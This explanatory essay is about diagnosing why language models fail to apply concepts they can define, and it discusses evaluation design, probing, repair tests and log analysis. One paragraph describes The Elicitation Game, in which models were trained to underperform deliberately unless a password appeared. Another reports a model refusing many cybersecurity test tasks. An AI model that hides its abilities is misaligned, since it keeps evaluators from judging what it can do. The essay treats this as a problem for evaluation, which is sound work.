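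The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as valid or not, generating new examples under set constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the error rate on concepts that the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, but the researchers doubled that error rate because guessing would get half of the questions right. A classification rate of 1 therefore means no better than chance.

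The table averages the results of the seven models in each domain, with the doubling removed. It gives the percentage of errors.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Examples of psychological biases were the hardest to classify but the easiest to generate, and game theory was the reverse. A model that lacked a concept should have trouble with it in every task, so much of the difficulty must come from the tasks. The failures are also less universal than the researchers' word "ubiquitous" suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, although each task had only about 11 items.

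### Spelling, reasoning and other demands

A slant rhyme pairs words with similar but not identical sounds, such as "time" and "mine". Suppose a model gives this definition and then gives "time" and "lime", a perfect rhyme, as an example. The model may not understand that its definition excludes perfect rhymes. Alternatively, it may lack information about the words' exact pronunciation, because it receives text as tokens rather than letters or sounds. Or it may have had to answer without first trying other pairs.

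An evaluator can check the second explanation by asking, in a new conversation, whether "time" and "lime" rhyme perfectly. Mancoridis and colleagues give a similar example. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't, so it had the information about sound that it needed but failed to use it in the poem.

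Tokenisation can't explain most of the results, because only four of the literary techniques (haiku, Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and anapest) depend on sound or syllables, and nothing in the other two domains does.

The lack of written reasoning may explain some failures. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but when prompted to give only a number, it could not name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2 (any length between 5 and 9 works). However, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did no better overall than DeepSeek-V3. It made fewer errors in classification (24% against 29%), about as many in generation, and more in editing (52% against 36%).

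The generation task had many auxiliary demands. A literary example might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and contain the word "gravity". A game theory example might need a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. One constraint for symmetric games requires that no number appear twice anywhere in the table, for either player. Read literally, this is impossible, because in a symmetric game every payoff available to one player is also available to the other. That constraint affects only one of the nine game theory concepts, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed on every one they had defined. It would help to know how many of the failed examples misapplied the concept and how many only violated a constraint.

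Some of the models' errors in classifying psychological biases may be reasonable disagreements. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a given bias, and the majority view became the right answer. Careful readers might disagree about whether, for example, someone's worry about a secretive girlfriend amounts to "naive cynicism".

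*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticises the use of Reddit posts and the doubled scores. However, its own conversion also halves the generation and editing scores, which the researchers had never doubled. Its main objection is that students often memorise definitions without understanding them, so a correct definition doesn't show understanding in people either. The study has no human scores that could settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples they chose to make the point.

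The objection weakens the claim that models misunderstand in ways no person would. But if people can recite a definition without understanding it, an evaluator has even less reason to treat a model's correct definition as evidence of understanding. The post itself accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation.

Requiring more than a definition predicted a little better whether a model could use a concept. In a simulation, Mancoridis and colleagues also required up to four correct classifications for a model to pass. The chance that a passing model would answer ten further questions correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40. If the errors had been unrelated slips, passing four questions would not have predicted performance on the next ten. The rise therefore suggests that the models understood some concepts better than others, which fits the idea that having a concept is a matter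 of degree.

### Models that disagree with their own examples

A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, such as slant rhyme, or it might have conflicting ideas of it. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they then asked the model that had written each example whether it was a true instance. If a model offers "time" and "lime" as a slant rhyme and later says they are one, it is consistently wrong. If it says they aren't, it can apply the concept when judging but did not when writing.

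The incoherence score is the share of mismatches, again doubled so that a score of 1 corresponds to chance. Scores ranged from 0.02 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so o3-mini's outputs were inconsistent about 1% of the time and GPT-4o's about 32%.

A second test starts from MMLU questions that a model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, and grades both versions. In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote a new one, about two people whose father's grandfather and mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly said that they were third cousins, but then graded this answer as wrong. The table shows both scores for five of the models.

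| Model | Incoherence about its own examples | Disagreement with its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The reasoning models were the most consistent about their own examples but not about their own answers. The LessWrong post notes this but has no explanation for it. The reasoning models may have written harder questions for themselves.

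Mancoridis and colleagues call the second score a lower bound on misunderstanding, but it is better read as a measure of inconsistency. They argue that when a model disagrees with itself, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and that the score will miss some errors that the answer and grade share. However, a wrong grade can come from a slip, such as miscounting the generations between cousins, rather than a misunderstanding. A model may also fail to introduce an error when told to, then correctly grade the altered answer as right, which counts as a disagreement.

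High incoherence can also have a simple cause. Half of the examples are meant to be false, so a model that gave the same verdict on every example would score 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, and a tendency to favor "yes" or "no" could produce that score without any conflict between concepts.

### Saying and doing in other tasks

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes a similar gap in models that can correctly explain how to compare decimals but can't do it reliably. It concludes that the models' architecture makes reliable execution impossible. That conclusion is too strong, because failures by particular models can't establish a limit on all of them, and written reasoning or a code tool often makes execution much more reliable.

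In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models played a market game in which sellers compete by choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases, but both described one and carried it out in only 1 of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better. Under one condition, it stated the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and acted correctly in the same percentage, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But its table reports a gap of 14.8% for that condition, which implies that the model sometimes stated a strategy without following it and about as often acted correctly without stating one. Evaluators should therefore compare what a model states with what it does in each case. Because a model can act correctly without stating the strategy, a poor definition doesn't prove that it lacks the concept.

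### What a model's internal activity can add

A model may hold information that it doesn't express in its answers. Researchers can look for this information with probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's final answer, but here the probe learns to predict some property of each sentence the model reads. If it succeeds on new sentences, the model's internal activity carries information about that property.

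He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Some pairs test grammar, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Others test meaning, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

A classifier can sometimes succeed by memorising sentences. As a control, the researchers gave each sentence a fixed random vector in place of the model's activity, trained the classifier on those, and corrected the score:

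corrected score = P × (1 + (0.5 − R) / 0.5)

P is the score with the real activity and R is the score with random vectors. If R is 0.5, which is chance, the correction doesn't change P. If R is 0.6, the correction multiplies P by 0.8.

The probes scored 97% on syntax, but the models scored only 56.1% when prompted to choose the better of two sentences. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities gave scores in between. The models did worse on meaning than on grammar by every method. Further training to follow instructions improved the prompted grammar scores but barely changed the probe scores, which suggests that the training made existing information easier to use.

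The probe score may be a less reliable measure of competence than He et al. assume, because the classifier learns from many labelled examples and may work out part of the answer itself. The random vectors don't rule this out because, unlike the model's real activity, they contain no information about the words in a sentence. A classifier could use that information to learn which words tend to appear in the acceptable sentences.

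Even if a classifier can detect the information in a model's activity, the model may not use it. The part of the activity that the classifier uses may not affect later layers, or another process may override its effect.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by altering how the model represents it internally and checking whether the output changes, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with the difference between "thinks" and "goes". Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) define competence in these terms in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two small early models, on 14 kinds of relation between words. In one item, the model has to fill the gap in "A laser is a (blank) which creates coherent light" with a word such as "device". A competent model's answer should change when researchers alter its representation of the relation "is a kind of", but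 not when they alter its representation of an unrelated relation.

In these tests, an alteration aimed at one property can damage others, so a changed answer may result from that damage instead. Davies and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers removed a property from BERT's early layers and the later layers often recovered it. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the property.

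### Absent, unretrieved or misapplied

When a model fails to use a concept, it may lack the concept, it may have stored the concept but not retrieved it for this problem, or it may have retrieved the concept and misapplied it. An evaluator can try to tell these apart by asking for a definition in a separate conversation, then adding the definition to the failed question, and then adding a hint about how it applies.

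| Diagnosis | Defines the concept when asked | Definition added to the question | Hint about its application added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Usually can't | May improve, if it can learn the concept from the definition | May improve |
| Stored but not retrieved | Can | Improves | Has little left to gain |
| Retrieved but misapplied | Can | Changes little | Improves |

A model may state the rule for dependent draws and still answer 9/25, as if the draws were independent. If adding the rule to the question corrects the answer, the model had stored the rule but not retrieved it. If the model still answers 9/25 with the rule in the question, it may not recognise that keeping the first marble out of the bag makes the draws dependent.

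In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on eight models, seven of them with reasoning on. They wrote 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean, drawing on culture, professional exams and technical exams. In the simpler questions, one rule applies and the model must judge whether the case meets the rule's condition. In the harder ones, two or more rules compete, such as a principle and its exception. The researchers based each new question on an existing one and kept the required knowledge the same.

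Supplying the relevant facts raised accuracy on the simpler questions to between 83.3% and 100% for seven of the models, so most of their errors there had come from knowledge they lacked or hadn't retrieved. On the harder questions, accuracy with the facts ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the rules relate to one another raised every model's score on those questions by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points, which suggests that they had been misapplying the facts. The line between missing knowledge and misapplication depends partly on definition, though, because knowing which rule is the exception could also count as knowledge.

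The results also depend on the model. Without help, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.3% on simpler questions and 81.7% on harder ones that require the same knowledge, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. These scores can't show how common such failures are, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong.

A model may also be able to apply a definition but fail to recognize when it needs to look for one, as *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) notes. In that paper, GPT-5.6-terra answered questions about contracts, which often define terms in their own way. Giving the model the relevant definition from the contract corrected more answers than it spoiled, but about half of the original errors remained.

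Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, took definitions and exercises from an algebra textbook. When GPT-4o failed an exercise, it could usually still state the concept behind it, although the researchers give no count. One exercise concerned the rational root theorem. If a fraction in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, its numerator divides the constant term and its denominator divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly but accepted a version with the numerator and denominator swapped.

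They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2-Math-7B, on quizzes about the textbook's concepts. In the most successful version, whenever the model failed every attempt at a quiz, they added the concept to the prompt and trained the model to make the same predictions without it. They tested the model on 140 textbook exercises, with no definitions in the prompt.

| Training | Exercises correct |
|---|---|
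| None | 46.4% |
| Quizzes only | 50.7% |
| Quizzes, and matching its own predictions with the concept supplied | 55.7% |

The last method teaches the model to behave as if it had the definition in front of it. Its advantage over quizzes alone suggests that the model sometimes failed because it didn't retrieve a concept it could use. But the advantage is only seven exercises, and the extra training may also have taught the model some algebra it didn't know. Gao and colleagues could check this by testing the untrained model on the same exercises with the definitions supplied. If the model solved an exercise only with the definition, that would show it could apply the concept there, and asking for the definition separately would show whether the model already knew it.

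## How can an evaluator decide between the two explanations?

Supplying a definition is informative only after the evaluator has ruled out simpler explanations for a failure. For example, if the grader rejects correct answers, a model can know the rule, apply it and still score badly. It therefore makes sense to start with the tests that could make the others pointless.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal |
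|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the questions and the grader | Solves a sample of the questions and reads the replies marked wrong | Flawed questions and scoring artefacts |
| 2. Allow enough output | Raises the token limit and looks for unfinished replies | Truncation |
| 3. Vary the prompt | Changes the wording, layout and answer format | Prompting artefacts |
| 4. Switch written reasoning on | Runs the same questions with and without steps | A method that the model can carry out only in writing |
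| 5. Label the remaining errors | Has people find and classify the first wrong step | Which repairs are worth trying |
| 6. Run contrast pairs | Edits each question so that the right answer changes | Whether the model responds to what matters |
| 7. Try repairs one at a time | Supplies a rule, a calculator or another missing piece | Which obstacle caused the failures |

At least two people should label the errors so that the evaluator can measure how well they agree. If the questions change a familiar assumption, the evaluator should run a comprehension check before trying the repairs. The evaluator should keep the same questions throughout, and return to earlier steps if something unexpected turns up, such as a contrast pair that exposes an ambiguity nobody noticed at the start.

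### Reading the transcripts

Flawed questions can be common. τ-Bench Airline tests whether an AI agent, a model that acts by using tools, can serve an airline's customers while following a written policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the estimated chance that an agent would solve a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

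These figures imply that the agents solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks that reliably. The researchers had searched for faults partly by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing those tasks was bound to raise the score. They checked each one by hand, but if they had checked the tasks that agents passed just as closely, they might have found faults that made those tasks too easy.

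The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different problem when it analysed 6,390 transcripts in 2025. A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages and the output of any tools. Nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model, which the institute calls B4, did not engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". These refusals counted as failures in the pass rate.

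The institute doesn't know how many more tasks B4 could have solved, because it did not rerun the tasks with the refusals fixed. Leaving the refused attempts out of the score wouldn't settle this either, since the model may have refused the harder tasks more often.

Two reasoning models in the same study hardly reasoned, although the researchers had set their reasoning effort to high. If a model barely reasons even with reasoning turned on, its scores with reasoning on and off will be similar whether or not it has the concept. Evaluators should therefore check how many reasoning tokens the model used.

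Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for this kind of review in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They recommend first dealing with faults outside the model, such as unclear instructions or missing tools, because these can distort measurements of its abilities. They then build scanners, which are automatic searches for a pattern. In their example, a scanner that searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals worded differently, so they replaced it with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

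A scanner needs the same human check as any model judge, and the sample of transcripts checked has to include some that the scanner did not flag, so that people can find what it misses. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading cases where a model solved harder tasks but failed easier ones. These cases are especially useful in a test of one concept, because a model that lacks the concept should fail both the harder and the easier tasks.

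Tools now exist for much of this work. UK AISI describes ready-made scanners that look for refusals and for attempts to use unavailable tools, and by October 2026 it had introduced Transect, which helps evaluators check their interpretation of an attempt against its transcript. Even a correct interpretation can leave the cause uncertain. For example, a model might often write "this is tricky" before a wrong answer only because hard questions produce both the remark and the error. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment, and a repair test is such an experiment.

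### METR's three kinds of failure

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines in 2024 that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. The evaluator first works on practice tasks and then runs a separate final test.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, with a fix that works on nearly all other tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fixes it even in the final test, or counts the attempt as a success |
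| Real | Has no obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill easily | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but leaves any failures that remain in the final test |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or fixes the main cases on the practice tasks and counts the rest as real |

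METR suggests some signs that a model's bad habit is spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can spot and correct it, and it recurs in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is.

METR presents this as informed guesswork. When it published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with the method or tested whether the three categories are natural groups. It also acknowledges that its scores could be too high if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious, and too low if they overlook easy fixes.

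METR's scheme is also meant to estimate what a model could do after someone makes a moderate effort to improve it, because users or thieves might make that effort. It isn't meant to identify missing concepts. Trouble with mental arithmetic counts as a real failure when the task leaves no alternative, but it isn't a conceptual gap. A missing rule of probability would usually count as a real failure too, because a sentence in the prompt that might fix it would be useless on most other tasks.

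To measure the effect of a fix, an evaluator should apply it to every question, not only the ones the model missed. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets about 50% right, and a second guess at the ones it missed would bring the total to about 75%, even if the fix did nothing.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether three models understand base rates. In one question, 2% of people have a disease. A test detects 90% of cases and also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The model has to calculate the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease:

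(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

Most of the positive results come from healthy people, because they far outnumber sick people. A model that ignores this base rate might answer 90%.

The evaluator writes 200 such questions and checks the answer key, the grader, the token limit and several wordings of the prompt. Each model then answers every question under four conditions. The percentages of correct answers in this table are invented.

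| Model | Answer only | Written reasoning | Reasoning and the rule | Reasoning and a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| B | 30 | 34 | 79 | 35 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 47 | 88 |

The models are indistinguishable when they answer immediately, but they fail for different reasons.

Model A has the concept. Its score rose by 52 points when it could write out its steps, although the prompt gave it no information about base rates. Its low score without steps is therefore poor evidence of a conceptual gap.

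The rule raised model A's score by a further 2 points, from 164 questions to 168. It got ten questions right that it had previously got wrong, and six wrong that it had previously got right. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two runs on the same questions, uses only these 16 changes. If the rule made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to six is:

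p = 2 × (8,008 + 4,368 + 1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.45

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get each total from 10 to 16 heads in 16 tosses, and 65,536 is the number of possible sequences. Doubling the sum includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the rule helped. With 16 changes, the split would have to be at least 13 to 3 for p to fall below 0.05.

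The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 6. The rule may therefore have had a small effect, but the interval rules out a gain anything like model B's 45 points. If many of the questions were variants of the same template, the changes would not be independent, and the evaluator would need a mixed-effects model instead.

Model A got 26 questions wrong both with and without the rule. The evaluator should read those replies next, since the questions may share a flaw, a confusing phrase or a feature that the rule doesn't cover.

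**Model B** is the best candidate for a conceptual gap. Neither written reasoning nor a calculator helped it much, but the rule raised its score from 34% to 79%. Chance can't explain this gain even in the least favourable case, in which the rule would have corrected 132 wrong answers and made 42 correct ones wrong.

An evaluator can test the diagnosis with a contrast pair, made by changing the share of people with the disease from 2% to 50%. The right answer then becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. A model that ignores base rates will answer 90% to both versions and be right about the edited one by accident. If model B repeatedly gives the same answer to both versions, and its written working never uses the base rate, slips and bad wording are unlikely explanations.

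**Model C** mostly has trouble with arithmetic. The rule barely helped, but a calculator raised its score from 45% to 88%. It must have set up most of the questions correctly, as a model does when it writes a correct program for a word problem. The evaluator should still check that the model used the calculator only for calculation, and did not look up the method or run a program that supplied it.

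A more direct test for model C would accept 0.018 / 0.116 as an answer. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) separates the skills in this way. Some of its questions require an expression with symbols and others one with numbers, but neither kind requires the calculated result. Another set gives the expression and requires only the calculation.

Separate scores also make it possible to check whether a diagnosis is consistent. Suppose a right answer requires both a correct setup and correct arithmetic, and that errors in the two are independent:

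accuracy = chance of a correct setup × chance of correct arithmetic

If the calculator makes the arithmetic perfect, model C sets up 88% of the questions correctly. Its arithmetic must then be right about 51% of the time, because 0.88 × 0.51 ≈ 0.45. No rule could then raise its score much above 51% without a calculator, which fits the 47% in the table. By the same calculation, model B sets up 35% of the questions correctly and gets the arithmetic right 97% of the time.

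A model with both weaknesses would be harder to diagnose. With model B's setup and model C's arithmetic, it would score about 18%. The rule alone would raise its score to about 41% and the calculator alone to 35%, so each repair would seem to leave most of the problem unsolved. Both together would raise it to about 81%, so after testing repairs one at a time, the evaluator should also test them in combination.

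### What a hint can do

Model B's improvement has three possible explanations. The rule may have supplied a concept the model lacked, prompted it to use one it already had, or revealed so much of the answer that the model didn't need the concept.

An evaluator can ask model B to state the rule in a new conversation, without the hint. If it can't, even when the question is worded in several ways, the hint probably taught it the rule rather than reminding it of one it already knew.

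The risk of giving away the answer is greatest when the hint contains it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added hints to medical questions given to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When the hint pointed to the right answer, accuracy rose to about 100%. When it pointed to a wrong answer, the models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases. High accuracy with correct hints is therefore weak evidence of medical knowledge.

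A rule can also give away the answer if the evaluator fills in the formula with the numbers from the question, because the model then only has to do the arithmetic. The hint should state the rule in general terms and stay the same for all 200 questions, so that the model has to work out which number belongs where. As another control, the evaluator can give the model a plausible but false rule of the same length. A model that applies the false rule as readily as the true one may be following instructions without understanding why the true rule works.

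Extra text could also affect the score regardless of its content, so the evaluator should try an irrelevant hint of equal length. If model B scores 35% with a rule about compound interest and 79% with the rule about base rates, the content of the rule made the difference. If it scores 79% with both, something else may have helped, such as a layout that led to more careful working.

Matching the length of the hints matters because longer hints may help less. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models gained less accuracy from longer hints. The longer hints also contained more repetition and irrelevant statements, so length itself may not have been the cause.

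*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat an action they have just seen fail, shows how to test this. The main effect remained when neutral text of the same length replaced the failure message, so length did not explain it. Most of the effect disappeared when the record showed a different action failing, but the paper notes that this control was not completely neutral because the two actions shared most of their words. A hint meant to be irrelevant can have the same problem. Another rule of probability might remind the model of the right one, so a rule about compound interest is a better choice.

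### Keeping the practice questions separate

Trying many prompts on the test questions and reporting the best score makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model guesses on 200 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator tries 20 prompts. Each prompt should score about 50%, but the best of them will typically score about 57% by luck. On new questions, that prompt would score about 50% again.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this as one of the most common and serious mistakes in work of this kind. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

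- an exploratory set of about two to five questions, for reading replies closely
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score only

With 200 questions, this would leave only 40 to 60 for the final comparison, enough to detect model B's gain but not a small one. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb, because what matters is the absolute size of each set. Base-rate questions are easy to generate from templates, so the evaluator could write a few dozen for tuning and keep all 200 for the final test. The tuning questions should come from different templates, because a prompt tuned on the same ones could still fit the test questions too closely.

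Test questions can also get into a prompt by accident. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent in τ-Bench's official code had test questions among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after finishing their evaluations, and then removed the agent from their analysis.

An unlucky choice of prompt can cause the opposite error. If the evaluator settles on the first prompt that works reasonably well for model A, model B may fail because the prompt doesn't suit it. The network accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do, as long as the scoring stays the same. Each model should then get a similar amount of tuning. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also calls for a baseline, a pilot study and reports of negative results. A record of the prompts that failed lets readers judge how hard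 the evaluator had to search for one that worked.

Repeated runs show how much of a difference comes from chance. The network notes that replies can vary even at temperature 0, for example because of how a provider batches requests. The evaluator could run model A twice without the rule and count how many answers change. If about 16 change, chance is enough to explain the 16 changes after adding the rule.

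### Why absence is harder to show

An evaluator can show that a model is able to apply a concept by finding one set of conditions in which it does so reliably, on new questions whose answers it could not have guessed or copied. Showing that the model can't apply the concept is harder, because the evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable set of conditions, and there is always another prompt to try.

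Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which *Deflating Deflationism* attributes to their receiving the word as tokens rather than separate letters. The wrong count therefore doesn't show that they can't count. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this kind of mistaken inference to what the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial", the refusal to recognise an ability in animals because it doesn't take a human form.

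Some experiments test whether evaluators can find an ability that is known to exist. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide certain abilities, for example by performing badly unless the prompt contained a password. Better prompts brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training did so on a coding task. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the coding ability was missing.

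These models had learned to hide what they could do, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models have abilities that prompts can't reveal. Further training is also an ambiguous test when a model's abilities are unknown, because it can teach a new ability as well as bring out an existing one. The evidence that the model already had the concept is stronger if very little training is enough, or if the training data contains no examples of the concept.

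When a model seems to lack a concept, an evaluator can estimate an upper bound on its success rate, but only for the conditions tested. If the model gets none of 200 new questions right, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of failing all 200. The bound doesn't apply to its success rate with a different prompt, a longer output limit or a calculator.

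The evaluator can strengthen the claim by testing the procedure. METR's guidelines suggest running it on a well-known reference model, to see whether the score is reasonable, and on a model with a password-protected ability. If the procedure misses an ability that the evaluator knows is there, its failure to find one in model B is weak evidence that model B lacks it.

A careful evaluator would therefore report that model B did not use base rates in its written reasoning under six prompts, with a generous token limit, and improved only when the prompt stated the rule. This is more useful than saying the model can't understand base rates, because other researchers can see which conditions remain untested.

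### What a claim about a concept requires

Even a well-run test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the ability or property the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of a disputed concept. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged a kappa of only 0.524.

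The researchers make eight recommendations. Several of them bear directly on the claim that a model understands base rates:

- **Define the ability.** The evaluator should specify whether the claim covers only medical tests or also cases such as spam filters and eyewitness reports.
- **Measure only that ability.** If the questions also require percentages and a particular answer format, the evaluator should test those skills separately.
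- **Choose representative questions.** If every disease in the test is rare, a model can do fairly well by always giving a low probability.
- **Prepare for contamination.** The best-known base-rate problems appear in many textbooks, so the test needs new ones, and some should stay private.
- **Analyse the errors.** If model C fails mostly on questions with awkward decimals, its score reflects arithmetic more than knowledge of base rates.

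Bean and colleagues apply the same checks to GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but its questions require reading comprehension, reasoning and arithmetic. They recommend letting models answer with an expression that the grader evaluates. The grader would then do the arithmetic for every model, as the calculator does for model C.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses statistics to separate abilities from scores. Social scientists often do this with latent factor models, which use patterns across many tests to infer a smaller number of unobserved abilities that could produce them. When applied to language models, this method tends to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects size, because larger models do better on almost everything. A rival method from computer science predicts scores from trends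 in model size and performance, but does not account for measurement error.

Kearns combines the two by assuming that a language model's size affects its abilities, that its abilities affect its scores, and that each score also contains some error. This combined version fitted results from a public leaderboard better than an ordinary latent factor model did. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the method based on size trends.

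Large models may do well on both a base-rate test and a spelling test simply because they are large, so a correlation between tests isn't enough to support a claim about base rates. If the base-rate test measures what it is supposed to, then among models of similar size, those that do well on it should also do well on other base-rate tests, and scores on it should be less closely related to spelling scores.

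This approach needs results from many models and tests, so it can help to validate a test but can't diagnose one model's failure. Kearns also argues that using many tests reduces the effect of faults in any one of them, but this works only for faults that the tests don't share. If every base-rate test requires difficult division without a calculator, model C will do badly on all of them, and adding more such tests will make the wrong diagnosis look more certain.
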